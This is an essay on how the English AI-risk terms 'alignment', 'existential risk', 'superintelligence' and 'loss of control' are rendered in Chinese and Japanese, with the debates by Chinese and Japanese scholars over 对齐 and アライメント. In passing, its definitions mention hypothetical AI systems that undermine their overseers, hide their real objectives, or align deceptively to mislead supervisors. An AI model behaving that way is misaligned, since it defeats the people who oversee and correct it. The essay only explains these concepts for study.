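# Translating "alignment", "existential risk" and other AI risk terms into Chinese and Japanese

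## The four English terms and how Chinese and Japanese borrow words

Alignment, existential risk, superintelligence and loss of control are four English terms central to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The argument connecting them is that developers may one day build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. If its goals are not aligned with what people want, people may lose control of it, and the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent. Anyone making this argument in Chinese or Japanese has to choose words for the four terms. Some of the available words already have a different everyday meaning, and some can't be understood by readers who know no English.

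### What the English terms mean

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original scientific work to wisdom and skill in dealing with people. A machine that only calculates or plays chess better than people therefore does not qualify. He left open what hardware or biology a superintelligence would run on. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which has appeared in Chinese and Japanese, brought the word to general readers.

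Existential risk is also Bostrom's term, and its definition is easier to misunderstand. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper, sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. An existential risk is global in reach and "terminal" in effect, meaning that its victims either die or permanently lose the chance to live the life they aspire to. Bostrom's formal definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes futures in which humanity survives. Of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, only the "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop beyond its present form. In a "shriek", our descendants do develop beyond it, but reach only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced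 civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in his book *The precipice* (2020), since translated into Chinese. He defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord names three ways to lose that potential: humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, or civilisation could survive in a terrible form that nobody can ever change, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

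On both definitions, an existential catastrophe can happen while people survive. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that humanity's potential can go unrealised even if the species survives indefinitely. In everyday English, "existential" either means "concerning whether something goes on existing", as in an existential threat to a company or a state, or refers to existentialism, the philosophy of Sartre and others. The idea of lost potential comes entirely from the technical definition, so a translator who follows the everyday meaning will choose a different term from one who follows the definition.

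Loss of control has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, uses the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions from research and law and found that they differ on basic points, such as whether the system must be more intelligent than people and whether control can ever return. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broad enough, read literally, to include a system that "deviates from rules established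 by human designers or operators". Pilots and car-safety regulators also use the phrase for an aircraft that leaves its flight path or a car that skids.

The word "control" is part of the trouble. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write about the subject at length seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if AI disrupted the food supply. The English phrase "loss of control" doesn't specify who loses control or what they lose control of, but a word in another language may specify one of these.

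### "Alignment" and the dispute over it

In everyday English, mechanics align a car's wheels, and office workers say they are "aligned" when they agree. In *Alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Mark Liberman adds the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a character's alignment is its moral outlook, lawful or chaotic and good or evil. In another Language Log post, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, he notes that the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote in 1976 about the alignment between people's conduct and what their culture expects of them. He thinks the AI sense is exactly the same.

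The AI researchers who adopted "alignment" had earlier used "friendly AI", a term Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used in his writing. A reader whom Liberman quotes recalls that the term confused people because its technical meaning was quite different from its plain one. English speakers had thus already dropped one name for this problem because of what it suggested to outsiders.

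It is unclear who proposed the new name. One participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, remembers the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting it to MIRI in 2014. Another participant asked Russell at a public event, and he said he had not coined it. MIRI preferred plain "alignment" to "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, also on LessWrong, traces the word's spread from a November 2014 essay by Russell to Yudkowsky in 2015, the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, a newsletter and a research forum in 2018, and Wikipedia and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in 2020.

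As more people took up the word "alignment", they used it for different things. Alignment is a relation, so the term's meaning depends on what should align with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three versions of this relation in the research literature.

| Ideal | What should line up | With what | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
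| Task reliability | An AI system's measurable behaviour | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents facts |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people really use them | Some outside standard of what is good for society | A recommendation system wins clicks and polarises its users |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system hides its real objective until nobody can interfere |

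Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete. The recommendation system in the table does what its developers intended, so it passes on task reliability but fails on social judiciousness. People who worry about misinformation welcome work to stop chatbots inventing facts, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), an earlier essay from the same circle, lists six separate problems that people call "the alignment problem". One reader replied that broad labels are useful, and that nobody wants to abolish the word "ethics" even though it also covers many questions. That is a fair defence of the English term, but a translator still has no single meaning to carry over, and a word that suits a chatbot learning to follow instructions may be a poor fit for a machine with concealed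 aims.

### Five ways to bring a word across

Pseudoerasmus' *Greater East Asia co-modernity sphere* (2014) describes two basic kinds of loan between languages. In a conventional loan, speakers borrow both the sound and the meaning, while in a calque they borrow only the meaning and rebuild the word from native parts. Translators can also give an existing word a new sense, explain the idea in a phrase, or leave the English as it is. Chinese has everyday examples of all five methods, and several appear in The Chairman's Bao's *What are the Most Popular English Loanwords in Chinese?*, a list for language learners.

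| Option | Everyday Chinese example | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|
| Calque | 热狗 (règǒu), hot dog | "hot" + "dog" |
| Sound borrowing | 巧克力 (qiǎokèlì), chocolate | "skilful" + "overcome" + "strength", picked for their sound |
| Existing word, new sense | 窗口 (chuāngkǒu), a window on a computer screen | "window opening" |
| Explanatory phrase | 手机应用 (shǒujī yìngyòng), an app | "mobile-phone application" |
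| English left as it is | APP | none |

Each option has a drawback. A calque looks transparent, but its parts can mislead. Nobody could work out from 热狗 (literally "hot dog") that it means a sausage in bread. A sound borrowing avoids that problem but gives no clue to the meaning. An existing word keeps its old associations. An explanatory phrase is usually the clearest of the five but the most tiresome to repeat, so writers tend to shorten it and lose the explanation.

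### Why Chinese leans to calques and Japanese can choose

Mandarin borrows very little. It even has its own compound for the kangaroo, 袋鼠 (dàishǔ, "pocket mouse"). Marginal Revolution's *Which major language has the lowest percentage of borrowing?* (2014) quotes a press report on the World Loanword Database, a survey of 41 languages in which 2 per cent of the Mandarin words are loans, the lowest share, against 42 per cent in English. Language Log's *Borrowability* (2009) describes a preliminary version, which covered 1,460 meanings in 30 languages and put Mandarin at 1 per cent. The survey uses a fixed list of meanings, so it does not test how languages handle new technical terms. One reader of the Language Log post also warns that the script can mask loans in Chinese, since a word that came from Japan in characters looks native.

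The usual explanation for why Chinese borrows fewer words by sound is its script. Chinese has no separate set of signs for sounds alone, so foreign words must be spelled with characters that each have a meaning, as in 巧克力 (chocolate). Two characters chosen for their meaning are shorter and easier to remember than a spelling by sound. Mark Hansell, who has published on the use of Roman letters in Chinese, disputes this explanation in a comment on Language Log's *The difficulty of borrowing in Chinese* (2025). He notes that Japanese has similarly restrictive syllables and borrows by sound all the time. It does so in katakana, a syllabic script used mainly for foreign words, whose signs are simplified Chinese characters. The state news agency Xinhua already has a list of characters for spelling foreign names, and Chinese speakers could use it as Japanese writers use katakana if they were willing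 and allowed to.

Hansell thinks the causes are political and social. In mainland China, most foreign words arrive through professional translators writing for people who know no foreign language, so translators tend to convey the meaning rather than the sound. In Taiwan and Hong Kong, more speakers are bilingual and officials interfere less, so more words come in directly. Another commenter reports that the mainland government forbids words in Latin letters in official communication, so state media write 美职篮 (Měi zhí lán, "American professional basketball") where almost everyone says "NBA". These claims come from readers' comments, not a study, and people in the thread disagree about how common some sound borrowings are on the mainland. But Hansell's comparison with Japanese is hard to rebut. The Chinese script makes calques easy, and official habit also favours them. "Laser" has been borrowed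 both ways: the formal term is 激光 (jīguāng, "stimulated light"), while 镭射 (léishè, "radium" + "shoot") imitates the English sound. Any AI risk term in a Chinese government document is therefore likely to consist of characters with meanings of their own.

A Japanese translator has more freedom, and can either form a compound from Chinese elements or write the English word in katakana. Compounds of the first kind are known as 漢語 (kango, "Chinese words"), and they make up about 60 per cent of the entries in a modern Japanese dictionary, including those built in Japan, according to the South China Morning Post. Borrowed and existing words are often both in use. Japanese speakers use ワイド (waido, from English "wide") alongside the native 広い (hiroi, "wide"), which covers more situations, and form hybrids such as ワイド画面 (waido-gamen, "wide screen"). A katakana term has few misleading associations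 and shows that the idea came from abroad, but readers who don't know the English word can't tell what it means by looking at it.

Chinese and Japanese share many words written in characters, but that doesn't guarantee that one translation will work in both. Maezono (2024), in *Chinese Loanwords in Mongolian, Manju and Japanese*, dates the borrowing of Chinese words into Japanese from the 6th century and borrowing in the other direction from the 19th. Some words were borrowed in both directions. 经济 (Chinese jīngjì, in Japanese 経済, keizai) comes from an old Chinese phrase about governing the world and helping the people; Japanese writers used it to translate "economy", and it returned to China with that meaning. A reader of Language Log's *Japanese lexical influence on other East Asian languages* (2025) was surprised to learn that even the Chinese suffix 性 (xìng, "-ness" or "-ity") follows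 Japanese usage.

But some words that share characters now differ in meaning. The characters for "hand" and "paper" make the Japanese word for a letter, 手紙 (tegami), and the Chinese word for toilet paper, 手纸 (shǒuzhǐ). Most such pairs differ less, and a smaller difference is more dangerous to a translator, because a term copied character for character will look correct in the other language while suggesting something slightly different.

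### Four questions to ask of a rendering

A word's everyday meaning matters because most people meet a term in a headline or a speech, without its definition, and will understand it in the sense they already know.

A narrow translation of any of the four terms can lose some of the cases that the English concept covers. For "existential risk", it can leave out a permanent dystopia in which everyone is alive. A translation of "superintelligence" should include wisdom and social skill as well as calculation, and one of "loss of control" should fit slow over-reliance as well as a sudden escape. A translation of "alignment" should apply both to a chatbot that follows instructions badly and to a powerful system that conceals its goals.

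A translation can add a moral, political or philosophical connotation that the English term lacks, which may help or harm the argument.

A translation's reach also depends on who uses it. A clumsy phrase in a government plan or a bestseller can reach millions of people, while a philosopher's carefully chosen term may never appear outside one journal.

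## Alignment: a translated word in Chinese, a sound borrowing in Japanese

Chinese researchers translate "alignment" with an existing word, 对齐 (duìqí, "line up evenly"), and give it a new sense. Japanese researchers write the English word in katakana, as アライメント (araimento) or アラインメント (arainmento). A Chinese reader who has never heard of AI safety can picture things being lined up, while アライメント means nothing to a Japanese reader who knows no English. But Chinese writers have drawn opposite conclusions from that picture, and some of their objections to AI alignment are objections to the word 对齐.

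### What 对齐 brings to mind

The character 对 means "facing" or "matching", and 齐 means "even" or "level". Chinese speakers use 对齐 for parts that should meet edge to edge and for text on a page, as in 左对齐 (zuǒ duìqí, "line up left"), the "align left" command in a word processor. Lining up a paragraph moves the text to a single, fixed margin that everyone can see, so anyone can tell at a glance whether the text is straight.

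Applied to AI, this makes people the margin and the machine the text. One technical definition fits the picture closely. Yi and Xie, in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, a 2023 article from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, define 对齐 as controlling AI systems so that they conform to human intentions, goals, preferences and moral principles. They then put this into a formula. A model M receives an input x and produces an output y. For each value vᵢ on a chosen list, such as harmlessness or fairness, an evaluator estimates the probability that y satisfies it. The model's degree of alignment is the sum of these probabilities, averaged over inputs and outputs:

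f(M) = E[ Σᵢ P(vᵢ | y) ]

Even a person's answer would fall short of the maximum, because the values are vague and evaluators make mistakes. Yi and Xie therefore compare the model's output with y\*, the output a person would give, and call the model sufficiently aligned when the average gap is smaller than some small number ε:

E[ Σᵢ | P(vᵢ | y\*) − P(vᵢ | y) | ] < ε

In this formula, the person's answer y\* corresponds to the margin that text is aligned with, and ε is how far the text may stray from it. The formula can be used only after someone has chosen the list of values and the person whose answers count. Much of the Chinese criticism is about those two choices.

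To line up with somebody can also mean to draw level with them, and at least one Chinese writer has understood alignment this way. *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, a blog post, sorts alignment into six levels. At the lowest, a program follows rules that people wrote. Higher levels include explainable systems, humanlike behaviour and humanlike reasoning. The fifth is a fully rational entity, in effect a human being realised in software, which the post calls the endpoint of alignment in the general sense. On this reading, a machine becomes better aligned by becoming more like us. Alignment researchers mean something else, since a machine could reason just as people do and still pursue terrible goals. The post comes from someone who works on these systems, but a single post can't show that the misreading is common.

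### How the Peking University survey stretches the word

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, wrote a Chinese introduction to the field for beginners, with a longer English counterpart. They work at Peking University. In their definition, alignment aims to make the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values, and it concerns a system's intentions and goals more than its abilities. They split the aim into four goals:

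- 鲁棒性 (lǔbàngxìng), robustness: the system keeps to its proper goals in unfamiliar situations and under attack, for example when a user tries to trick it into a harmful answer.
- 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng, "explainability"), interpretability: people can understand the system's internal reasoning. Tests of behaviour alone may fail if the system is dishonest.
- 可控性 (kěkòngxìng, "controllability"): people can oversee the system and correct it, and it doesn't resist being shut down or given new goals.
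- 道德性 (dàodéxìng, "morality"), ethicality: the system upholds human norms and values, so it doesn't harm people or show bias against a group.

The English initials spell RICE, and the Chinese text keeps that acronym in Latin letters. The Chinese word for robustness, 鲁棒, imitates the sound of "robust" with characters that mean roughly "rash" and "stick", so even Chinese computer scientists don't always translate by meaning.

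Text is aligned to a single fixed margin, and a reader can see at a glance whether it is straight. The survey by Ji and colleagues gives AI alignment four goals and states that no generally accepted standard for measuring it exists. The requirements also change over time. The survey describes a repeating cycle with two halves, 前向对齐 (qiánxiàng duìqí, "forward alignment") and 后向对齐 (hòuxiàng duìqí, "backward alignment"). In the forward half, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In the backward half, people test it, regulate it, and revise the requirements for the next round because practical needs or society's morals have changed. Each round should leave the system 越来越对齐 (yuèláiyuè duìqí, "more and more lined up"), a phrase that would be odd for a paragraph of text but suits a process that never quite finishes.

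Ji and colleagues usually explain 对齐 with another word, 一致 (yīzhì, "in agreement" or "consistent"). They use it in their definition and again when they ask whom AI should agree with. In one place they write 契合 (qìhé, "fit closely"). Either could have served as the name of the field, and 一致 would have avoided the image of lining text up with a margin, because it describes agreement without implying that one side moved. But 对齐 works better as a verb. A researcher can 对齐 a language model, and the survey uses it with a direct object.

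The choice of 对齐 looks settled by 2023. Yi and Xie use it without defending it in an article they submitted that July. The Chinese edition of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, cited in Sun and Wang's *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026), also came out in 2023. Its Chinese title is 人机对齐 (rénjī duìqí, "human-machine lining-up"), which adds the two parties, human and machine, that the English title leaves out.

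### What the compounds add

Chinese writers seldom use 对齐 on its own for long. They attach other words to it, and each addition changes the meaning a little.

| Chinese term | Literal sense | English term | What the compound adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí) | "value" + "line up" | value alignment | Limits the subject to values; 价值 can also mean economic worth |
| 价值观对齐 (jiàzhíguān duìqí) | "outlook on values" + "line up" | value alignment | Makes values something a person or society holds |
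| 人机对齐 (rénjī duìqí) | "human-machine" + "line up" | AI alignment | Names two parties, but not which of them moves |
| 超级对齐 (chāojí duìqí), also 超对齐 (chāo duìqí) | "super" + "line up" | superalignment | Attaches "super" to the lining up, not to the machine |
| 不对齐 (bù duìqí) | "not lined up" | misalignment | Describes a state |
| 未对齐 (wèi duìqí) | "not yet lined up" | misalignment | Hints at an unfinished job |
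| 对齐失败 (duìqí shībài) | "lining up" + "fail" | misalignment | Implies that somebody tried |

Chinese writers use both 价值观对齐 and 价值对齐 for "value alignment" and treat them as the same thing. *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence* (Jin and Liu, 2025), a psychology article from Beijing Normal University, uses 价值观对齐 in its title and 价值对齐 in a section heading. Yi and Xie also switch between the two. The longer form is a little clearer because it can't be misread as being about prices.

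"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of aligning systems more intelligent than people. Readers can easily take the term, in Chinese as in English, to mean especially thorough alignment. The blogger with the six levels reads it roughly this way, placing Sam Altman's "super alignment" at the level of humanlike reasoning, as a higher grade of the same quality. Ji and colleagues use 超级对齐 for OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher and 超对齐 for the wider problem of guiding machines that surpass humans. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it. The term has lasted longer in Beijing, where Jin and Liu belong to a municipal key laboratory for AI safety and 超级对齐.

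None of the three Chinese terms for misalignment carries over the "mis-". In English, a misaligned system may be firmly pointed at the wrong thing, but the Chinese terms mean only that lining up hasn't happened or didn't work. The difference is slight, because 未 often means only "has not" in formal Chinese, and the definitions make up for it. Jin and Liu define 未对齐 as undesirable or harmful behaviour that departs from human intentions, and give the pursuit of power or resources as an example. Someone who sees only the word may still think of an unfinished job rather than the actual danger, a machine with a goal of its own. The survey's 欺骗性对齐 (qīpiànxìng duìqí, "deceptive lining-up"), for a system that behaves well in order to mislead its supervisors, comes closer to describing that danger.

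### Does 价值观 turn alignment into content control?

价值观 is an ordinary word for what people think important, but it is also used in official ideology. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold 社会主义核心价值观 (shèhuì zhǔyì héxīn jiàzhíguān, "core socialist values"). The same article forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the splitting of the country. An official could easily read 价值观对齐 ("value alignment") as obeying that article. That reading would also fit the image of lining up text with a margin, since the state has already written the standard and can check a chatbot's answers against it.

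The researchers who use the word mean something broader by it. Yi and Xie compare China's AI ethics norms with those of the United States, the European Union and UNESCO, and find all such lists too vague, too narrow or inconsistent. They propose testing each candidate principle with a version of Kant's categorical imperative, asking whether people could want every AI system to follow that principle. Fairness and honesty both pass, and they link fairness to the traditional Chinese virtue 义 (yì, "righteousness") and honesty to 信 (xìn, "trustworthiness"). Jin and Liu want basic rules that reflect universal human values, together with a database of preferences from many cultures. They don't believe that one set of values is correct for every AI system.

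Yi and Xie also gave ten Chinese and Western language models a moral psychology questionnaire covering care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They asked each question three times and averaged the answers. The newer models that developers had trained to behave well leaned strongly towards care and fairness, but scored even lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity than LLaMA, a model without such training. Yi and Xie think this is because developers already try to prevent toxic language and bias, which correspond to care and fairness, whereas the other three values vary more between cultures. They warn that a short questionnaire may not give stable results. Still, alignment training seems to have favoured some moral outlooks over others, even though nobody used the vocabulary of Chinese ideology.

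Practitioners feel pressure from regulators. The blog post *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment* describes one of the main alignment tasks for current models as making their answers fit the ethical views of whoever writes the rules. The blogger calls for models that conform to socialist values, marking the sentence as sarcasm, and complains that regulators endlessly update lists of words. He thinks engineers who have tried to align a model with values that serve the country shouldn't bear too much blame when it goes wrong.

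But this pressure doesn't depend on which compound a writer uses. The philosopher Xu Yingjin of Fudan University uses 人机对齐, which contains no word for values. Xu's *The Philosophical Challenge That the "Human-Machine Alignment Problem" Poses to DeepSeek* (2025) lists anti-humanitarianism, xenophobia, terrorism, separatism and subversion as the extremely harmful ideas that an aligned system should exclude. The last three also appear in the Interim Measures. The psychologists who write 价值观, by contrast, talk about universal values. Using 价值观 may make it easier to present content control as alignment, but the regulations would apply to Chinese chatbots whatever researchers called their field.

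### Objections to the word

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, argued in a 2026 essay that value alignment is a pseudo-concept. He objects partly to the word itself, which he calls "an engineering verb" because it assumes that an objective target exists and that technicians can get steadily closer to it. He argues that it also treats values as fixed at one point in time. He prefers the political verb "deliberate", because people who deliberate have no target until they work one out together, and they can change it later.

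Sun and Wang, two philosophers at Southeast University in Nanjing, start from the same word and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their view, 对齐 implies structural balance. Two things that line up are on an equal footing, so the term suggests that AI is a subject in its own right and not just a tool. They find present practice unbalanced because people try to impose their values on a passive machine, and they describe value alignment as "taming" a system to be like us. They recommend setting "value" aside for a while and thinking about what 对齐 requires.

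Both readings are possible, since the word can describe soldiers lining up with one another, which suggests balance, or a paragraph lining up with a margin, which doesn't. Because careful readers can take it to imply either a partnership or a fixed standard, neither argument can settle what engineers ought to do. The survey from Peking University also answers Wang Huanchao's point about frozen values. Its requirements change with each turn of the cycle, and Ji and colleagues mention the view that AI systems' values should keep improving over the long term and never become permanently locked in. They use 对齐 for a process that the everyday word doesn't describe very well.

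Xu's smaller and better point about wording is that human users are not 整齐划一 (zhěngqí huàyī, "neat and uniform"), an idiom that contains the same 齐 as 对齐. Text can line up with a margin only if the margin is straight, and Xu writes that alignment loses its focus when users want conflicting things. An English speaker could make this last objection just as well, because it no longer depends on Chinese vocabulary.

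### Objections to the idea

The critics' best question is who chooses the values. Wang Huanchao starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and that no common measure can rank them. Engineers can't remove these conflicts, so somebody has to choose. Wang argues that a few companies on the American West Coast now choose for everyone, which he calls "value ghostwriting". When a company writes that its model should be fair, it has already picked one of the ideas of fairness that philosophers have disputed for two thousand years. Most of the people it claims to represent don't know that anything has been written in their name. Wang also compares alignment to airport security checks that reassure passengers without stopping attackers. In his view, alignment makes people less anxious about AI and gives companies something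 to show regulators, but doesn't make AI safer.

Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, collects related worries: even people in the same country and period disagree about morality, values change over time, and alignment may entrench the dominant values, often those of white, middle-class Western men. It may also give more power to the machines' operators. In a January 2024 newspaper article, Professor Liu Yongmou, one of the critics Xia cites, called AI alignment a dangerous experiment. According to a blog post responding to him, Liu says that an artificial pet dog should presumably align with dogs, not people.

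These objections would hold in any language. The usual reply is that people who disagree can still share some common ground. When the blogger had GPT-4 evaluate Liu's article, it answered that developers could look for widely shared principles and let a system adapt to local values beyond them. Jin and Liu concede more, accepting that designers and experts can't decide alone what AI should align with. They say the answer has to come from continuing social negotiation and testing, which is close to Wang Huanchao's deliberation. They think psychology can find out what people value but can't show that they are right to value it.

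Zilan Qian, who published the English version of Wang Huanchao's essay, thinks his criticism is too harsh on researchers who do real and important work. One of her readers replied that his frustrations are legitimate but that he offers no better solution. Neither reply refutes his strongest practical demand, which is that companies claiming to represent human values should disclose who wrote their documents, who took part, and how they settle conflicts. A company could meet that demand and continue its alignment work, so the demand is an argument for doing alignment more openly. To support his claim that alignment is all theatre, he would need evidence that the methods fail, and OpenAI's closing of one team doesn't show that.

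Xu frames the question of who decides as a choice between two ancient Chinese systems of government. The Zhou kings left much of their realm to local lords, while the Qin emperors ruled from the centre and imposed uniform standards. Xu's example of the Zhou approach is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download and retrain. Local users can give a model their own values, but someone with bad intentions can also remove its safeguards. His example of the Qin approach is ChatGPT, where one company keeps control and a single set of values flattens cultural differences.

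To test DeepSeek, Xu posed as an unmarried woman with a good income, her own home and a fondness for dogs and music, and asked whether she should marry soon, as her parents wished. The answer was that if she woke up each morning looking forward to the day, her present way of life was right. Xu saw this as Western liberalism, since it didn't mention raising children or duties to the community, which a Confucian might have raised. He attributes this to the Chinese internet, where he thinks the writing on marriage mostly reflects urban middle-class women. If he is right, a model controlled by a Chinese company, or even by a local user, won't necessarily have local values, because it has already learned others from its training text. This is only one conversation, and many Chinese readers might agree with DeepSeek.

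Xu's solution is to distinguish 前见 (qiánjiàn, "fore-judgement") from 偏见 (piānjiàn, "prejudice"). Everyone relies on quick assumptions, and many of them come from a culture worth keeping. They become prejudice when a person or a machine clings to them despite clear counterexamples. Xu argues that large language models can't revise their assumptions this way and that researchers need a different design. Part of his technical case is out of date, such as the statement that ChatGPT handles about 4,000 characters at a time. The distinction is useful because people can use it to judge how a system treats evidence without all having to agree on a list of forbidden opinions. But it doesn't explain why Xu's own list includes separatism and subversion, which are political categories that somebody has to define.

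### When people line up with the machine

Three of the critics also doubt that values pass only from people to AI. Sun and Wang call the opposite process 逆向价值对齐 (nìxiàng jiàzhí duìqí, "reverse value alignment") and divide it into three stages. First, a system appears to share human values and people stop checking. Next, people adapt to it, for instance by phrasing their questions the way a program would. Finally, whatever a computer can't calculate begins to seem unimportant. Wang Huanchao notes that the exchange is lopsided because one system can talk with hundreds of millions of people at once. He says that the MIT Media Lab followed 4,200 long-term users and found after 18 months that their ideas of good writing had converged. He also says that teachers quoted in a Cambridge paper saw pupils' essays growing more like ChatGPT's. He gives no title or author for either study, and Sun and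 Wang argue mostly from philosophy, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for the survey's alignment cycle. Revising the requirements to match people's values is a good answer to the charge that alignment freezes them. But if people have picked up their values from the last generation of machines, each revision partly records the machines' influence, and the requirements and the values drift together while every check shows that they line up.

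Xia thinks that today's alignment failures come from too little intelligence. In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and gets a flood, because the broom follows his words but misses what any person would have understood. According to Xia, a machine will only grasp what matters in a situation if something matters to the machine, which requires a vulnerable body and interests of its own. But such a machine would form its own values and might turn against us. For that case he proposes replacing alignment with 价值共生 (jiàzhí gòngshēng, "value symbiosis"), meaning that people and machines should benefit from each other's existence and recognise each other's values. He doesn't choose between alignment and value symbiosis because he thinks each suits a different stage of technology.

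The case for a body has weakened since then, because language models without one now regularly infer what people mean, not just what they literally ask for. Xia's symbiosis also relies on the control it is meant to replace. To keep the peace, he would have designers make machines prefer deserts (so that they don't compete with us for land), leave the production of their electricity in human hands, and stop them from becoming more generally capable than people. Similarly, Sun and Wang begin by asking people to regard AI as an equal, but end by recommending limits on its lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence, including a mathematical decay function that makes a system gradually stop working. These may be sensible precautions, but people alone set them, so both proposals still depend on a human standard for AI.

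### アライメント or アラインメント

The Japanese word has two spellings, アラインメント, which includes the n of "align" as ン, and アライメント, which omits it. Okamoto's *AI Alignment as Legal Science* uses the shorter form in its title and nearly everywhere else, but the longer one appears in the introduction. His reference list shows his switch to the shorter form, with アラインメント in the titles of two of his own papers from 2023 and アライメント in one from 2024. Readers will hardly notice the difference, but a search for one spelling can miss articles that use the other.

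The katakana word forms compounds as easily as 对齐 does. Okamoto's keywords include 価値アライメント (kachi araimento, "value alignment") and 法的アライメント (hōteki araimento, "legal alignment"), which join Chinese elements to the English sound. Japanese writers could not simply have copied the Chinese term, because its characters, 対斉 in Japanese form, don't form an ordinary Japanese word. Japanese already had other candidates, such as 整合 (seigō, "consistency") and 一致 (itchi, "agreement"), the latter written with the same characters in Chinese. These remain useful as explanations, though neither makes clear to a newcomer what should agree with what.

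Because アライメント doesn't convey its meaning by itself, Okamoto begins by defining it. He says the term has no established definition and offers his own, which is making AI 沿う (sou, "run alongside" or "follow") the goals people intend and the norms of society. The verb suggests keeping to a course rather than matching a straight edge, since a road can 沿う a river through all its bends.

Okamoto, who works at a law firm, includes social norms in his definition of alignment, and he counts the law among the norms that an aligned system must follow. If alignment only meant doing what people intend, a system that obeyed a user's illegal instruction would count as aligned, which he finds unacceptable. Adding ethics to the definition doesn't solve the problem, since many illegal acts aren't immoral, which is why companies employ compliance departments. His definition doesn't rank these norms against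 the user's goals, although his example only makes sense if the law comes first.

He also prefers law to ethics because laws are written down and dated. As a child he asked someone in a hospital waiting room to stop smoking, and his parent apologised for him, because the hospital provided ashtrays. Anyone can look up when the law on smoking changed, but nobody can say exactly when smoking there became wrong. For AI, he proposes a component that judges whether each output is lawful before release. An image generator, for example, would compare each new picture with its training images and hold back any that a court might find too similar under copyright law. A system trained only in ethics would stop only the pictures that make an ordinary person uneasy.

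This takes alignment a long way towards legal compliance, even though Japan doesn't have China's rules on ideology and アライメント has no political associations. That's another reason not to attribute the same tendency in Chinese to the word 价值观. Okamoto also shares some of the Chinese philosophers' doubts. He calls AI alignment a human-centred idea and thinks that living with machines more intelligent than people will also require AI rights. But he can't reach these doubts by examining the word, as Sun and Wang do, because the parts of アライメント mean nothing in Japanese.

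### A clear word or a blank one

Opaque words take time to explain. A Japanese newspaper that prints アライメント has to add an explanation, which may become the only part readers remember. Whoever writes the explanation also has a lot of power over how readers understand the term. Okamoto could add the whole of the law to the concept in one sentence, and the word itself would give readers no reason to object.

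The drawback of a transparent word is harder to see, because people think they have understood it. A Chinese reader who pictures text and a margin correctly understands that the machine should adjust to people. But the same reader may wrongly conclude that there is a single, obvious standard, that checking is easy, or that alignment means bringing machines up to our level. The survey from Peking University corrects the first two mistakes for its readers.

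Writers are also tempted to leave a word undefined when it seems clear. The blogger mainly criticizes Liu Yongmou's article for not using "alignment" in one consistent sense. English speakers have the same trouble, and Xu finds academic definitions of the alignment problem in general somewhat vague. Okamoto had to explain what he meant by "alignment" before he could begin.

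## Existential risk in Chinese: survival, existence or extinction

Chinese researchers had settled on 对齐 for "alignment" by 2023, but "existential risk" has several competing translations, built on different words. 生存 (shēngcún) means survival, 存在 (cúnzài) means existence or being, and 灭绝 (mièjué, literally "wipe out completely") means extinction. None of these words includes the idea of lost potential, which is part of the technical definition of existential risk.

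| Chinese term | Literal sense | What it suggests without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 生存风险 (shēngcún fēngxiǎn) | "survival risk" | A danger to life, or to a company's staying in business |
| 生存性风险 (shēngcúnxìng fēngxiǎn) | "survival-type risk" | The same danger, as a technical category |
| 生存危机 (shēngcún wēijī) | "survival crisis" | An emergency that has already begun |
| 存在风险 (cúnzài fēngxiǎn) | "existence risk" | "There is a risk" |
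| 灭绝风险 (mièjué fēngxiǎn) | "extinction risk" | The death of a whole species |

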